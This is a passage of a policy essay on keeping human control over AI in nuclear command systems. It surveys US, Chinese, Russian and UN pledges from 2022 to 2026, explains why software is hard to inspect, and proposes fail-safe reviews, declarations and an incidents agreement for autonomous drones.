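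The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules to limit dangerous behaviour by American and Soviet ships and aircraft. The two navies' warships had been shadowing each other so closely that an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in 1967. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks, such as pointing guns at a passing ship. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints in private. The agreement did not end all incidents, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, but it gave the two navies an agreed standard and a routine way to complain.

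In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in the two capitals that exchange messages about missile launches and treaty obligations. Such messages help only if they reach the crews who watch for launches. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible attack.

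These arrangements are a better starting point for AI than the missile treaties because none of them requires inspectors to count anything. The hotline worked without either side knowing how many missiles the other had, and a captain could see whether another ship kept its distance.

### What governments have promised about AI

The promises on human control differ in what they cover. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* notes that nearly the same words appeared in a 2024 document on military AI from a summit in South Korea. The United States endorsed the document, but China did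 not.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a shorter version of the 2022 pledge, which omitted the word "informing" and said that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A president who personally orders an attack based on a machine's mistaken summary would keep the 2024 pledge but might break the 2022 one. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, connects the Biden–Xi statement to the familiar worry that leaders might hand the decision to a machine. Four days before the two presidents met, Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had warned that existing initiatives neglected two other routes to nuclear escalation, autonomous conventional weapons and decision-support software.

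On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanding that governments maintain human control and oversight over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Although the resolution uses the word "demands", Assembly resolutions of this kind have no legal force.

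The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. The resolution cites promises on human control made by four of the governments that declined to support it.

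One American objection is known from a companion resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now said it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. Britain and France did not oppose the companion text or abstain on it, so they probably objected to something specific to the nuclear one. They may have disliked having countries without nuclear weapons set rules for those that have them. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Observer Research Foundation, 2026) lists the divide between these two groups among the nuclear resolution's limits, along with rivalry between the major powers.

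| Promise | Covers the final decision | Covers the information behind it | Nuclear-armed states that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes | United States, Britain, France |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Yes | No | United States, China |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Yes | Yes, as part of command systems | None voted for it |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Yes, for "major" military operations | Unclear | United States, China, by the American account |

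The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session and called for discussion at meetings of parties to relevant treaties. The NPT Review Conference, scheduled for April and May 2026 in New York, was an obvious place for that discussion because the 2022 paper had come out of the same process. But the conference could not have settled the matter for every nuclear power, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In June the UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the three-day exchange of views in Geneva as informal. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, wrote in September that nuclear states had still not held sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice.

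In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome for governments to act now against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball spoke at a related assembly in Castel Gandolfo. His prepared remarks, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), quote the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for analysing large amounts of data. His statement doesn't show that AI advises on launches, but if any of this analysis informs nuclear decisions, the 2022 pledge already applies to it, and outsiders cannot tell how officers keep control of it.

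### Washington, Beijing and Moscow since September

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' published descriptions, which match closely except in what they call the technology. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons.

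Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plan on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he announced something closer to a military rule, saying both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being ..." (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

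This understanding would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to major conventional attacks, which matters because a fast conventional campaign can threaten nuclear forces by accident. But no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said that the two countries should ensure "AI remains under human control". Neither government has defined "major" or "involved", so a general who approves a whole campaign could count as involved even if software chooses every target.

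Russia has accepted less than the other four permanent members of the Security Council. It joined the statements that nuclear war must never be fought and the pledge in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks. It took no part in the 2022 paper or the Biden–Xi statement, and it voted against both UN resolutions on military AI. The Assembly's nuclear resolution cites pledges of human control from the United States, China, France and Britain, but none from Russia.

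This doesn't prove that Russia intends to automate launches. Its defence ministry's own researchers wrote in 2021 that officials should keep the final decision. Ryabkov's comments suggest that the obstacle is Russia's reluctance to negotiate on human control by itself. He said that nuclear risks cannot be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability, and that new military technologies make a purely nuclear approach too narrow. Russia could therefore agree to discuss AI, but only as part of negotiations that also cover subjects such as American missile defences. An agreement on human control would then have to wait until those wider negotiations succeeded.

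### Why software is hard to inspect

The New START inspections worked because a missile takes months to build and cannot be in two places at once. Cheating with missiles is also useful only on a large scale, so random checks were likely to catch it. Copying a program, however, takes seconds and costs almost nothing, and a satellite cannot see the copy. One hidden copy of a program that can launch missiles is enough to cheat, so an inspector would have to search every computer that might have a link to the weapons.

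Inspection results would also go out of date quickly. Loading extra warheads onto a missile force takes cranes, crews and time, but a technician could replace a program a minute after the inspectors left. A permitted program may differ from a forbidden one by only a single setting. For example, software that ranks attack options for a general could, with one new connection, send its first choice directly to the missile crews.

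Cryptography helps with a small part of this. A government could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its software, which is a short code calculated from the file and would change if anyone altered the file. Inspectors could later confirm that the machine they inspected held the same program. They still would not know whether there was a second machine in another room, or what a machine-learning program would do in a crisis that its developers had never simulated. Governments are also unlikely to let an enemy examine their command networks closely, because the inspection might reveal how to disable them.

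A promise that a human will decide is also hard to verify. Inspectors could watch two officers turn their keys in an exercise, but that would show only that one route to a launch includes people. They would have to prove that no route leaves people out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's nuclear weapons.

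However, some of the machines that software controls are large and slow to build. Governments could adapt the SALT II rule on missiles with several warheads and treat any uncrewed vehicle that can patrol with a nuclear weapon as autonomous, whatever program it runs. They could then ban or limit such vehicles. A total ban would be easiest to check, because a single confirmed vehicle would be a violation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* judges fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky with today's technology. But Russia would have to give up Poseidon, and would probably ask for limits on missile defence in return. The ban would also not cover software inside a headquarters.

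### What could still be agreed

Governments can take some useful steps without inspecting each other. One is a nuclear fail-safe review, a thorough, independent and periodic check of a country's own weapons and related systems to reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviewers could make, such as that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews that cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as the launch chain.

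This kind of review protects the country that carries it out even if no rival does the same. Rivals would have little way of knowing whether the review was honest, but governments could share their methods without sharing the results. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons are a precedent. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them publicly in December 1962, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar. A method for finding hidden links between two warning programs might be just as safe to publish.

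Governments could also declare their procedures in more detail. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. He also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for operational safeguards instead of a broad principle. A government might declare, for example, that satellite and radar warnings reach its officers separately before any program combines them, and that no machine-learning software has access to launch codes. Rivals could not confirm this directly, but legislators and auditors at home would have a specific text to check their armed forces against.

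A country can make such a declaration more believable by visibly handling its weapons in a way that fits it. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first cannot be verified, but for decades China kept most of its warheads away from its missiles, which was consistent with the promise. For a pledge on human control, the equivalent might be to keep crews on every vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon.

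Rules on warning data would be harder to negotiate but could prevent more dangerous mistakes. At the end of 1999, when governments feared that computers would fail as the date changed to 2000, American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado for several weeks and watched for missile launches, so that neither country would mistake a software fault for an attack. The two countries signed an agreement in 2000 to set up a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

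A modern agreement could ban governments from feeding false data into each other's early-warning systems, since a false warning could start a war. The ban would need to leave them free to deceive the sensors and search software used to find mobile missile launchers, because decoys that hide launchers make a first strike less tempting. Cheating would be difficult to prove, but each side has a strong reason not to make the other believe it is under attack. New START's ban on interfering with the satellites used for verification lapsed with the treaty, and reviving it would be a modest first step.

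Countries could also tell each other which sites their targeting software must avoid. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and fuel plants, and have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. Governments would be more reluctant to list the radars and communication cables that their nuclear forces use, because an enemy could use the list to choose targets.

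An incidents agreement for autonomous systems looks the most practical of these ideas. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed one in 2021, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It might require uncrewed ships and aircraft to keep a minimum distance from crewed ones, carry recognisable signals, and stay out of announced areas. It should also give governments a way to tell each other quickly that a drone has malfunctioned. The 1972 agreement does not cover submerged submarines, so the parties would need new rules for underwater drones that might one day follow missile submarines.

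Such an agreement avoids much of the inspection problem because it regulates what a drone does rather than the program inside it. A captain can record how close a drone came without knowing why. The rules would protect nobody if a government could escape blame by calling every provocation a software malfunction, so each country would have to take responsibility for what its drones do, whatever the cause. The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry the reports if the two governments extended it to military systems.

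### Do unverifiable promises matter?

Sceptics argue that a promise nobody can check restrains only governments that would have behaved well anyway. A strong example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapons without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments remained uncertain about the programme's size until people who had worked in it defected.

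The usual reply is that governments do not need inspectors to stop them from doing something foolish. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely ever to hand nuclear launches to machines, because leaders have good reasons not to. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, because its leaders saw little military use for it. A promise not to automate nuclear launch would likewise be easy to keep if automation mainly endangers the country that adopts it.

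Horowitz's argument about secure forces implies that whether a country would keep a pledge of human control without inspections depends on how vulnerable its nuclear forces are. Suppose automating launches adds 0.05 percentage points to a country's yearly risk of nuclear war, through accidents. For a country with submarines safely at sea, automation might cut the yearly risk of being attacked only from 0.10% to 0.09%. Its total risk would rise, so it would keep its promise without inspections. For a country with ten exposed launchers, automation might cut the risk of attack from 1% to 0.8%. Its total risk would fall by 0.15 percentage points, so it would have a reason to cheat.

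Self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for a vulnerable state such as North Korea, which has made no such pledge. A rival could change that state's calculation more effectively by easing its fears about the safety of its forces than by asking it to sign a pledge.

Self-interest also gives governments less reason to keep the wider promise of 2022, because AI in intelligence work seldom looks like a nuclear risk. An intelligence chief who adopts a faster AI program may honestly believe that people are still in control. Honest governments are the most likely to break this part of the promise without noticing, and they would benefit from audits even if no rival read the results.
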